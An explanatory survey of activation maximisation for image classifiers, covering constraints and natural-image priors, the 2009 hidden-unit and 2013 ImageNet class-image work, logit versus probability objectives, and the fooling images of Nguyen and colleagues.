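# Synthesising images that maximally activate a neural unit, without natural-image priors

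## What the method looks for, and why natural-image knowledge is left out

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation by optimisation, is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one element of a trained network, starts from random noise or a blank image, and changes the pixels step by step until that element responds as strongly as possible. Researchers treat the resulting image as an indication of what the element detects.

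The method builds on an idea from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Such an input is called the cell's preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, traces the idea from this work to 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and others turned the search for a preferred stimulus into an optimisation problem. The search is much easier in an artificial network than in a cat, because the experimenter can calculate which change to the image would raise the response instead of guessing.

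Versions of the technique differ in how much they draw on real photographs. The simplest versions give the search no information about what a photograph looks like, and the result depends on the network and, usually, a few general rules about smoothness or pixel range.

### Classifiers, units and activations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Much of the older work in this field uses CaffeNet, a small variant of the AlexNet classifier. CaffeNet takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input is a list of 154,587 numbers. It scores 1,000 labels, including "volcano", "candle" and "bell pepper". It was trained on ImageNet, whose 2012 version held about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

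The network turns its input into scores through a series of layers, eight of them in CaffeNet. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before. A unit is an element that computes one of these numbers, and the number it returns for a given input is its activation. In the most common design, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and returns the total, or zero if the total is negative. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores for each photograph with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Activation maximisation begins after training and keeps the weights fixed.

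Many layers are convolutional, meaning they apply each small set of weights at every position in the picture. The responses of one set across all positions form a channel. "Unit" can therefore mean a single neuron at one position, a whole channel, or an output. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that early units of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, respond to edges and curves, and later ones to things like floppy ears and wheels. It also describes a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so not every unit has a single kind of thing for a picture to show.

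The last layer has one output unit per label. Its activation, before any further processing, is the logit, and one can think of it as the evidence the network has gathered for that label. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $s_i$ its probability. If a classifier has only three labels, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first label has a probability of 0.67. If the other two logits fall to −3, that probability rises to 0.99, although the first logit is still 2. A search that maximises probability can succeed by lowering the other logits in this way, and most researchers maximise the logit instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that maximising logits gave better-looking pictures, though they were not sure that this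 difference was the reason. The softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. However, an image that raises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the one for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike, and it may then fail to show what is specific to the hartebeest unit. The 2019 survey recommends maximising the logarithm of the softmax for this reason.

The search produces a synthetic image, which is called a class image when it is made for an output unit. Because an output unit stands for a label, one would naturally expect its class image to resemble photographs with that label.

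### Climbing the gradient

Write $x$ for an image and $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit. The aim is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

or in words, the image $x^*$ for which the activation is highest. No one can try all the candidates. With 256 possible values for each of CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers, the count of possible images is roughly a 1 followed by 372,000 zeros.

The gradient makes the search feasible. Take one colour value of one pixel, raise it by a hair, and note how fast the activation goes up or down. The gradient is the list of these rates for every value in the image. A procedure called backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the unit back to the pixels. Training relies on the same procedure, except that training holds the picture fixed and changes the weights, while activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. Each step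 adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The experimenter chooses the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error and stops when the activation reaches some level or after a set number of steps.

Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every image, so each step of gradient ascent adds a small multiple of those weights to the image. After enough steps, the weights dominate the initial noise and the image looks like them. The activation keeps growing unless something limits the pixel values. For units deep in a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the activation has many local peaks. Gradient ascent can only be expected to find one of these, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025)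 notes. In practice, runs from different random starts often end in similar images, according to the 2019 survey.

The experimenter never has to propose what the unit might detect. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) describes the result as a superstimulus for a neuron whose feature is unknown in advance. The target can be a single neuron or any other quantity that the network computes from the image and that has a gradient.

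### Searching a collection instead

The obvious alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These are its dataset examples. The formula stays the same except that $x$ may now only be a member of the collection $D$:

$$x_D = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

A common practice is to look at the top nine.

Dataset examples are ordinary pictures, so anyone can describe them. They are also varied, and include pictures that activate the unit weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most, whereas a plain optimisation run returns a single extreme case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider this variety a big advantage, and much of their article is about getting similar variety from optimisation.

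But the collection is a tiny part of the space of images, and it may lack some inputs that would greatly help a researcher understand the unit. The nine photographs that activate the unit most may show only one of several kinds of thing it responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a statistical problem. Strong activations are rare, so if a researcher keeps every picture above some cut-off, many will be only just above it, and a slight change in the cut-off can replace them with others that suggest a different interpretation. They derive this mathematically and confirm it on a two-dimensional toy distribution. How much it distorts a given set of photographs will depend on the unit.

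The more serious problem is that a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the picture alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

### From no constraint to real photographs only

An unconstrained search over all images usually produces one that people can't recognise. In the 2019 survey's example for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, the network classifies the finished image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static. The static is a high-frequency pattern, a fine, noise-like variation between neighbouring pixels that can strongly excite a unit. So nearly everyone adds some constraint from a range of options, often as a penalty $R(x)$ that the search subtracts from the activation.

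| Constraint | What it adds to the search | Image data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the gradient of the unit | None |
| Generic constraint | Limits on pixel values, a penalty on roughness, blurring, or random shifts, rotations and changes of scale at each step | None |
| Measured image statistics | Colour correlations from real photographs, colours of real image patches, or an average photograph as the starting point | Summary measurements |
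| Learned image generator | A second network, trained to draw realistic pictures, through which every candidate image has to come | A large collection of photographs |
| Real images only | A fixed collection from which to pick | The photographs themselves |

The usual penalty on roughness is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The random shifts, rotations and rescalings are called transformation robustness. They work because a pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel loses its effect when the image moves slightly, so the optimisation favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Both techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025), which extracts features from a classifier's activations and then edits them, visualises those features using only generic constraints: a start from random noise, a penalty on large pixel values,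 total variation, and random padding, shifting, scaling, rotation and cropping.

Authors disagree about where in this range knowledge of natural images begins, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, list blurring, jitter and total variation as "natural image priors", alongside colour patches taken from photographs. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes random transformations as pulling the result towards natural image statistics. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, by contrast, treat these techniques as simple heuristics and reserve the phrase "learned priors" for models of real data.

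Part of the confusion has a mathematical source. The 2019 survey rewrites activation maximisation as a way of drawing samples from a probability distribution, with the update rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ stands for the chosen unit. The first term moves the image towards a strong response from that unit. The second moves it towards images that are probable under $p(x)$, whatever distribution the researcher has adopted. The noise provides variety. If $\epsilon_2$ is zero the search has no constraint, which amounts to treating every possible image as equally likely. A rule that shrinks all pixel values a little at each step corresponds to a bell curve centred on a blank image. On this reading every constraint is a prior of some sort, and the formula is indifferent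 to whether $p(x)$ came from a million photographs or from somebody's armchair.

To judge what a synthetic image proves, we need to know where $p(x)$ comes from. A natural-image prior is a constraint that carries information measured or learned from photographs, while a generic constraint uses no image data. Blurring and jitter are generic. A smoothness penalty can remove fine detail or merge two blobs, but it cannot add a feather or a wheel. Despite its title, *Deep Image Prior* (2018) also proposes a generic constraint, because it passes the image through an untrained generator network to avoid the biases that powerful learned constraints can introduce.

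A search that uses no image data can still take in a little natural-image knowledge, because the person who chooses the strength of the smoothness penalty knows what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, say that they tried settings at random and kept those that gave the best pictures. A trained generator brings in far more natural-image knowledge than this kind of tuning does.

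### Reasons for leaving photographs out

The first benefit of leaving out natural-image knowledge is that a researcher can tell what the network contributed to the picture. Under generic constraints, the bell pepper class image tends to show several scattered pieces rather than a whole pepper, and the 2019 survey raises the question of whether the network ever learned the shape of the entire vegetable or only local clues such as shiny green skin. If a generator trained on photographs then produces a complete pepper, the question stays open, because the generator alone could account for the completeness. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) notes that the contributions of a learned prior and of the network under study are hard to tell apart in general. Nguyen and colleagues concede the risk in their survey, but reply that their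 own generator could also draw blurry, cut-up and colour-swapped images, so it does not force realism on everything. This is a fair defence of the generator's flexibility, but a viewer still cannot tell which parts of a particular picture came from the generator and which from the network.

Leaving photographs out also helps to separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. *Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and co-authors, examines 3b:379, a curve unit in InceptionV1. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector. The synthetic images for the curve units of that layer show curves, even when the researchers add a term that rewards variety. Simple drawings of curves confirm this reading, and the best of them push such units up to 24 standard deviations above their average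 activation on photographs. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, explains that everything in the synthetic image is there because adding it made the unit fire more, which establishes a causal link.

A natural-image prior weakens that argument. In photographs, curves of the right size often belong to clocks, so a constraint that favours realistic images also favours a dial and numerals around the curve, whether or not they help activate the unit. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give another example. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates the lawn mower unit, it is unclear whether the grass contributed. Grass in an image synthesised for the unit is stronger evidence that it did. But their image came from a learned generator, so this inference also assumes that the generator does not tend to add grass under lawn mowers regardless of the unit, an assumption that is unnecessary when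 no generator is used.

A third, practical consideration is that gradient ascent with generic constraints needs only the network. People often download trained networks without the photographs used to train them, and sometimes without any record of what those photographs were. Dataset examples require a collection that resembles the training material. A learned generator relaxes this requirement, but it must still be trained on photographs, and the 2016 generator gave its best pictures for networks built like the one it had learned to invert.

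Finally, a unit may respond to something nobody thought to look for. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other. They had not expected such a feature and were confused by it at first, though it later seemed obvious that it helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. A collection sorted by human labels has no category for it. A network may also respond to features that no test set contains, which is more worrying. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted such features on purpose. They pasted a small smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label of those images to "bullfrog". After training, adding the emoji to a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Planting this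 and eleven other triggers lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points. Someone who inspects the network with ordinary photographs will not see the emoji and has no reason to suspect it, but a search over all images could find it.

This last reason is weaker than the others as an argument against every prior, because searches with a learned generator have also produced surprises. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". It returned branches without birds. When the researchers removed the bird from a real photograph by hand, the network's caption still mentioned one. A search with a strong prior can therefore turn up familiar things in unexpected combinations, but it cannot return a pattern that the generator is unable to draw.

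### The case against

The main objection to leaving out natural-image knowledge comes from the same literature. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe weakly constrained images as "less connected to real use". A network in use receives photographs or other inputs from its users, and almost none of these resemble images made by unconstrained gradient ascent. High-frequency patterns are the clearest example. They reveal something true about the unit, because they do excite it, but they do so in ways that do not occur in real life. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider them closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a small, calculated alteration causes a network to misclassify.

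Even with constraints that remove the static, a synthetic image still shows the unit at its extreme. *Curve Detectors* raises this doubt about its own method. A unit might behave quite differently at moderate activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of thing altogether, though viewers tend to assume that its response just weakens gradually as images look less like the synthetic one. The paper therefore argues that there is no substitute for looking at how the unit responds to real images. Unit 3b:379 fires in about 11 per cent of cases, and strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each level occurs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. When the authors weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent. They consider this consistent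 with a curve detector, and attribute the rest to labelling errors, subtle curves and noise. The synthetic image did show the right feature in this case, but the authors needed photographs to establish that.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, find that the inputs which activate a unit most are not always those for which the unit contributes most to the network's prediction. They prefer to choose real images by the unit's calculated contribution to the output. Their criticism also applies to dataset examples chosen by activation, so it is not an argument for using a prior. Casper and colleagues add that people often find machine-made features hard to describe, and that a recognisable shape in a synthetic image may not be what influences the network. A less visible pattern in the same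 pixels could be responsible, and only further tests would show whether it is.

Many researchers respond by using both kinds of evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses dataset examples to show how a feature behaves on ordinary inputs, and synthetic images to isolate what activates it. Olah and colleagues consider the two together already quite a strong argument about what a unit detects.

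Zhou and colleagues want a single procedure that strikes the balance. If the search cares only about activation it may drift into high-frequency noise, and if it cares only about realism it returns generic pictures that have nothing to do with the unit. Their proposal is to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp(\beta\, s(x))$$

where $p(x)$ describes natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. With $\beta$ at zero this yields ordinary photographs, whatever the unit. As $\beta$ grows, images that excite the unit take up more and more of the distribution. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from natural images, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The guarantee is only as good as $p(x)$, though, and in practice Zhou and colleagues have to take $p(x)$ from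 a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs, which brings back the difficulty of telling the network's contribution from the generator's.

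## The first images: hidden units in 2009 and ImageNet classes in 2013

The earliest synthetic images came from networks much smaller than CaffeNet. From 2006 on, researchers could train networks with several layers by training one layer at a time, without labels. They mostly compared the results by error rates, but they could also look at the first layer. Each first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so researchers can print its weights as a small image, called the unit's filter. These filters often look like pen strokes in units trained on handwritten digits and like edges in units trained on patches of photographs. A unit in the second or third layer has weights on other units instead of pixels, so it has no filter to print. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) looked for an equivalent picture for those units.

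### Hidden units in 2009

They studied two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers, which are layers between the input and any output. A deep belief network learns the probability distribution of its training images and can generate new ones from it. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore its input after random corruption, in this case black and white specks. Both learn without labels, so no unit was assigned to a digit or an object, and nobody knew in advance what a given unit would detect. The training data were 2.5 million greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and many stretched or bent by a program, and 100,000 patches of photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels.

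The search had one constraint:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $\theta$ is the trained weights. The researchers fix the norm $\lVert x \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, at $\rho$ so that higher contrast alone cannot raise the activation. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the best image of norm $\rho$ is $\rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is the unit's own filter, rescaled. The method therefore reproduces the pictures researchers already had for the first layer, and it also produces pictures for layers that had none.

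Erhan and his co-authors gave each pixel a random value between 0 and 1 and then followed the gradient. After every step they rescaled the whole image so that its norm equalled the average norm of the training examples, and they stopped when the activation hardly rose any more. They did not keep individual pixels between 0 and 1. Restricting pixels to that range made the results for the digits worse, and they argued that an image meant to work like a filter need not stay within the range of the data.

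For the digits, some of the third-layer images looked like "pseudo-digits". For the photographs, the second layer of the deep belief network produced gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), while the second and third layers of the autoencoder produced corners, among other things. The deep belief network's first-layer filters had looked poor compared with the autoencoder's, but its second-layer images changed the authors' opinion of it. They remarked that someone who saw only the first layer might have dismissed the network as a bad model of photographs.

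They also showed each image to all the other units, to check whether it was specific to its own unit or a vague pattern that excites everything. After they corrected for units that respond to almost anything, each image mostly activated its own unit.

### Nine starts, one image

The authors were most surprised by how little the starting image mattered. They ran the search nine times per unit, each time from a different random image, and kept the result with the highest activation. Most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. A third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks, so they concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the function had, in effect, one peak.

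The runs no longer agreed when the researchers moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to patches of 20 by 20. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied for one picture to sum up a unit. But according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, runs on far larger classifiers often agree, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

Nine matching images are good evidence that the search is stable, but rather weak evidence that the unit detects only one kind of thing. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the training photographs of a class into ten clusters and started one search from the average of a few photographs in each. For the "grocery store" unit of CaffeNet, some searches ended in rows of produce and others in a shop front. The unit's activation therefore has more than one peak, but searches from random noise may keep climbing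 the same one.

### Parts of digits and whole digits

A deep belief network can generate images, which gives a second way to picture a unit. Erhan and his co-authors kept one unit switched on while the network generated samples. These samples were much more likely to look like real digits than the images from activation maximisation, which looked more like parts of images. Erhan and his co-authors thought these parts might describe the unit more accurately, since a whole sample also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it.

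Bayes' rule explains why the two can differ. If $h = 1$ means that the unit is on, then

$$p(h = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h = 1)\, p(h = 1)}{p(x)}$$

Sampling draws images from $p(x \mid h = 1)$, the images that are common when the unit is on. Activation maximisation approximately looks for the image that maximises the left-hand side, which is calculated with $p(x)$ in the denominator. An extremely rare image can therefore score very highly if it is even rarer when the unit is off. The two methods agree only if nearly all the probability in $p(x \mid h = 1)$ is concentrated on one image.

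The third method in the comparison was an older one that skips the search altogether. It adds up the first-layer filters, each multiplied by its connection to the second-layer unit. Suppose the unit's activation is $v^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where the rows of $W$ are the first-layer filters, $v$ holds the connections, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that squeezes each first-layer response between 0 and 1. The gradient is then

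$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = W^\top \big( v \odot \sigma(Wx) \odot (1 - \sigma(Wx)) \big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. As long as no first-layer unit is close to 0 or 1, this points roughly towards $W^\top v$, which is the weighted sum of filters. As the image changes, some first-layer units approach their limits, and the search can take account of that while the sum cannot. The authors found that the sum recovered only parts of the features and that activation maximisation gave sharper ones, though they had no objective measure and were judging by eye.

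### ImageNet classes in 2013

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. The labels made it much easier to choose a target, because each output unit in a classifier has a known label. In a network trained without labels, an experimenter who wants the unit for some category first has to find it using a separate set of labelled pictures.

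Their network had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before. Its first guess was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the validation photographs, and for 17.7 per cent the correct label was not among its first five. They wrote the objective as

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $I$ is the image, $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of the whole expression is $\partial S_c / \partial I - 2\lambda I$, so a step of size $\epsilon$ gives

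$$I \leftarrow (1 - 2\epsilon\lambda)\, I + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}$$

Each step fades the image slightly and then adds some of the gradient. The image stops changing when the two effects balance, at $I = \frac{1}{2\lambda} \, \partial S_c / \partial I$, so a smaller $\lambda$ allows stronger contrast. The paper does not give the value of $\lambda$, which makes its images hard to reproduce exactly.

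Shuffling all the pixels of an image leaves this penalty unchanged, so it doesn't favour smooth areas or continuous outlines over static. The penalty is lower for many small changes than for a few large ones. Changing 100 pixel values by 1 gives a penalty of 100, whereas changing 10 of them by 10 gives 1,000, although the total change is the same. Zhou and colleagues list the penalty among the hand-designed constraints that may introduce outside bias, and favouring faint, widely spread patterns is one such bias.

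The search began from an image of zeros. The network was trained on photographs from which the average training image had been subtracted, so zeros represented that average image, not black. Adding the average image back after the search gave the result normal colours.

Simonyan and his co-authors published images for twelve classes, listed in Jha's (2022) slides on *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*: dumbbell, cup, dalmatian, bell pepper, lemon, husky, washing machine, computer keyboard, kit fox, goose, limousine and ostrich. They called such images understandable and noted that a single image captures different aspects of a class's appearance. They did not test whether people could name the classes without the captions.

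Later authors were less satisfied with these images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced further constraints because the earlier images were hard to recognise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes recognisable fragments that do not fit together, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, in unnatural colours. It also explains the extra heads. At each step, plain gradient ascent both strengthens the ostrich parts already in the picture and begins new parts elsewhere, because both changes raise the "ostrich" logit. We would therefore expect repeated heads even if the network has learned that an ostrich has one head.

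### Logit or probability

Simonyan and his co-authors also tried maximising the probability of the class. The images were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation that such a search can succeed by lowering the other logits. That is a plausible explanation, but the formula for the gradient suggests another. With logits $a_j$ and probabilities $s_j$, the gradient of one probability is

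$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i \left( \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

Inside the brackets, the first term raises the chosen logit. The sum lowers all the logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which Simonyan and his co-authors wanted to avoid. The factor $s_i$ in front, which has nothing to do with rival classes, shrinks the gradient when the chosen class has a low probability. If a classifier with 1,000 labels starts with no preference, $s_i$ is 0.001 and the gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand. When $s_i$ is close to 1, the sum almost equals the first term, so they nearly cancel. A search for high probability can therefore be slow at the beginning and stall at the end for purely numerical reasons.

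*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows the stall in 1,000 images that an algorithm altered step by step to fool a classifier. The highest logit kept rising after the probability had levelled off at its maximum, so the probability alone no longer showed any change.

Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $s_i$ and leaves the brackets unchanged. If slow starts were the main problem, this should solve it. The 2019 survey reports that the logarithm works well, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization*, found an equivalent reformulation no better than the raw probability. The two findings may well be compatible, because the survey's evidence comes from searches through a learned image generator, and *Feature Visualization* also considers probabilities a sound target when there is a strong learned prior. Without one, it may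 still be easier to lower the 999 other logits than to raise the target's.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, by Zhu and Cangelosi, repeats the reason given in 2013 for using the logit. It covers three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

### The algorithm, step by step

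A short program shows how little the method needs. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a course project from about October 2021, applies it to VGG19, an ImageNet classifier that anyone can download already trained. The program runs in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor. It works as follows:

1. Start with a picture of 300 by 300 pixels in random colours, and rescale the values to lie between −1 and 1.
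2. Forward pass: run the picture through VGG19 as far as the chosen layer, and average the chosen channel's responses over all positions. The example uses channel 47 of a layer called block4_conv1.
3. Gradient: compute the gradient of this average by backpropagation.
4. Normalisation: divide the gradient by the standard deviation of its values.
5. Step: multiply the result by 0.1 and add it to the picture.
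6. Clipping: replace any value above 1 with 1, and any value below −1 with −1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until they have run ten times, then convert the values back to ordinary colours.

The normalisation matters because gradients can differ greatly in size between units. After step 4 a typical gradient entry is around 1, so a typical colour value moves by about 0.1 per round, a twentieth of its range, and the same step size works for every unit. Normalising also removes any factor that multiplies the whole gradient, including the $s_i$ of the previous section. A program that normalises therefore takes the same steps whether it maximises a probability or its logarithm, apart from rounding errors.

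Clipping takes the place of the fixed norm of 2009 and the penalty of 2013. All three stop the image from growing without limit, but they favour different images. This is easiest to see for a unit that just computes a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w$:

| | 2009, hidden units | 2013, class images | 2021, VGG19 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Random values | Zeros (the average training image) | Random colours |
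| Target | One hidden unit | One logit | Average over one channel |
| Limit on the image | Fixed norm $\rho$ | Penalty $\lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$ | Every value between −1 and 1 |
| Best image for a weighted sum | $\rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$ | $w / 2\lambda$ | +1 where $w$ is positive, −1 where it is negative |

The first two limits give faithful copies of the weights, at different contrasts. If the search runs long enough, clipping drives every value to one extreme or the other, so a pixel with a tiny weight ends up as vivid as one with a large weight. Ten steps are usually too few for this, but other implementations run for much longer. *Optimizing inputs*, Fleuret's handout for a deep learning course, uses 250 steps to raise the "paper towel" logit of the related network VGG16, and Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000.

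The program uses no smoothing or random shifts. Its author compared the image for another channel of the same layer with the one in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, and found them "not identical, but clearly the same feature". This comparison was by eye and covered only one channel in a middle layer, so it does not show that ten plain steps would work as well for an output unit, where the unconstrained search tends to produce static.

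### One neuron or a whole channel

In the 2009 networks, each hidden unit was connected to the whole image, so the only kind of target was a single unit. In a convolutional network, the experimenter can maximise either a single neuron or the average of its channel. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the layer block4_conv1 has 32 by 32 positions, so each of its 512 channels contains 1,024 neurons.

A single neuron depends only on a limited area of the picture, its receptive field. Pixels outside that area have a gradient of zero and keep their starting values. Fleuret shows this for VGG16 by maximising one neuron in the centre of the tenth convolutional layer and another in the thirteenth. The second pattern is larger because the deeper neuron has a larger receptive field, and pieces of objects begin to appear in it.

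Maximising the average activation of a whole channel fills the picture with copies of the same pattern. The gradient of the average combines the gradients from all positions, and each pushes the image towards that pattern at its own position. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* are made this way. They are easy to look at because the viewer needn't search for the pattern.

But the channel target favours repetition. A neuron that detects a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, responds fully to one such edge. The average over all positions is highest when the picture contains as many of these edges as will fit, so the search tends to produce stripes. Someone who sees only the stripes could mistake the unit for a stripe detector. The receptive fields of neighbouring neurons also overlap, so the best picture for the channel is a compromise and need not contain the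 best pattern for any one neuron.

This affects how far we can trust an observation by Zhu and Cangelosi. They found repeated tiles in the images for the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and suggested that the repetition might help the network recognise things at different positions and sizes. But they had maximised whole channels, which would favour tiling anyway. Images for single neurons in the same channels would be a better test. The vision transformer has no channels in the strict sense, so they combined one number from each patch's description, which raises the same problem.

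### Traces of photographs in the barest version

Each of these searches uses a few numbers measured from image data, but none compares its image with a photograph. The 2009 search used $\rho$, the average norm of the training examples, which sets the contrast of the result. At a given contrast, $\rho$ doesn't affect which shapes appear, but a deep unit may prefer different shapes at different contrasts.

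Almost every classifier takes normalised input. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, the software library behind the short program, the standard preparation for such networks reverses the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-green-red and subtracts the ImageNet average from each, without changing the scale. The input values then span about 255 units around zero, and an image of zeros has the average colour of ImageNet.

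The VGG19 program prepares images as if for a different network, InceptionV3, so VGG19 receives values between −1 and 1. For VGG19, this is a nearly uniform field of average colour, with less than 1 per cent of the full contrast. The pattern evidently survived, given the match with OpenAI Microscope. However, the program never reverses the colour channels, so the printed picture swaps red and blue relative to what VGG19 processes. Anyone drawing conclusions from the colours of a synthetic image has to check the channel order first.

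The trace is largest in the 2013 class images. The search starts from the average training image, and the penalty pulls the image back towards that average at every step. Adding the average at the end only undoes the earlier subtraction. In the probabilistic reading, the penalty is a bell curve centred on the average photograph. By a strict definition this is a natural-image prior, though a very weak one, because an average over 1,000 classes contains no recognisable object. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses averages that carry much more information. Each combines only 15 similar photographs of one class, chosen to steer the search towards a particular kind of picture.

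## Unrecognisable images and the expectation that class images resemble training data

The 2013 class images contained recognisable pieces of animals and objects but did not look like photographs. This counts against the method only if there was good reason to expect a resemblance.

### The expectation as an argument

The reasoning behind the expectation has four premises:

1. Training raises the logit of a class on photographs with that label, relative to the logits of the other classes.
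2. The trained output unit also responds more strongly to new photographs of the class than to photographs of other things.
3. The images to which the unit responds most strongly of all lie close to these photographs.
4. Gradient ascent finds one of those images, or something much like it.

If these premises are all true, the class image should resemble the training photographs. The premise about training just describes the procedure. The premise about new photographs is supported by test results, since the version of AlexNet that comes with the software package Caffe picks the correct label out of 1,000 for 57.4 per cent of them. Gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, but runs from different starting points often give similar results, so an unlucky starting point is unlikely to be the main problem.

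The premise that the images producing the strongest responses are close to the training photographs has much less support. Training evaluates the logits only on those photographs, so nothing directly limits the unit's response to any other image. An output unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, and this sum has no maximum. If an image produces larger numbers in that layer than any photograph of a real pepper does, the "bell pepper" logit can rise above the level that any such photograph reaches. The premise would be true if the unit instead compared its input with a stored average photograph and responded less the more the two differed.

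A more modest expectation is that the class image may look odd, but that a viewer can still name the class.

### Images that AlexNet labels with near certainty

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images for every class of two networks, hoping the images would be recognisable. The networks were LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent, and the Caffe version of AlexNet. They measured success by the network's confidence, the softmax probability of the chosen class.

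Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. If the altered image scores higher for any class than that class's current best image, it replaces that image.

They ran the algorithm with two ways of describing an image. In the direct version, each pixel value starts out random and changes independently. In the indirect version, a small pattern network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so it tends to produce symmetric and repeated shapes. Users of the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable objects with such networks by selecting the pictures they liked, so the indirect search could have produced recognisable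 objects too.

Both methods fooled LeNet easily. Within 50 generations, the direct search had found static that LeNet labelled as each digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The pattern networks reached the same confidence with more regular shapes. Images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half, roughly where a handwritten 2 has its base.

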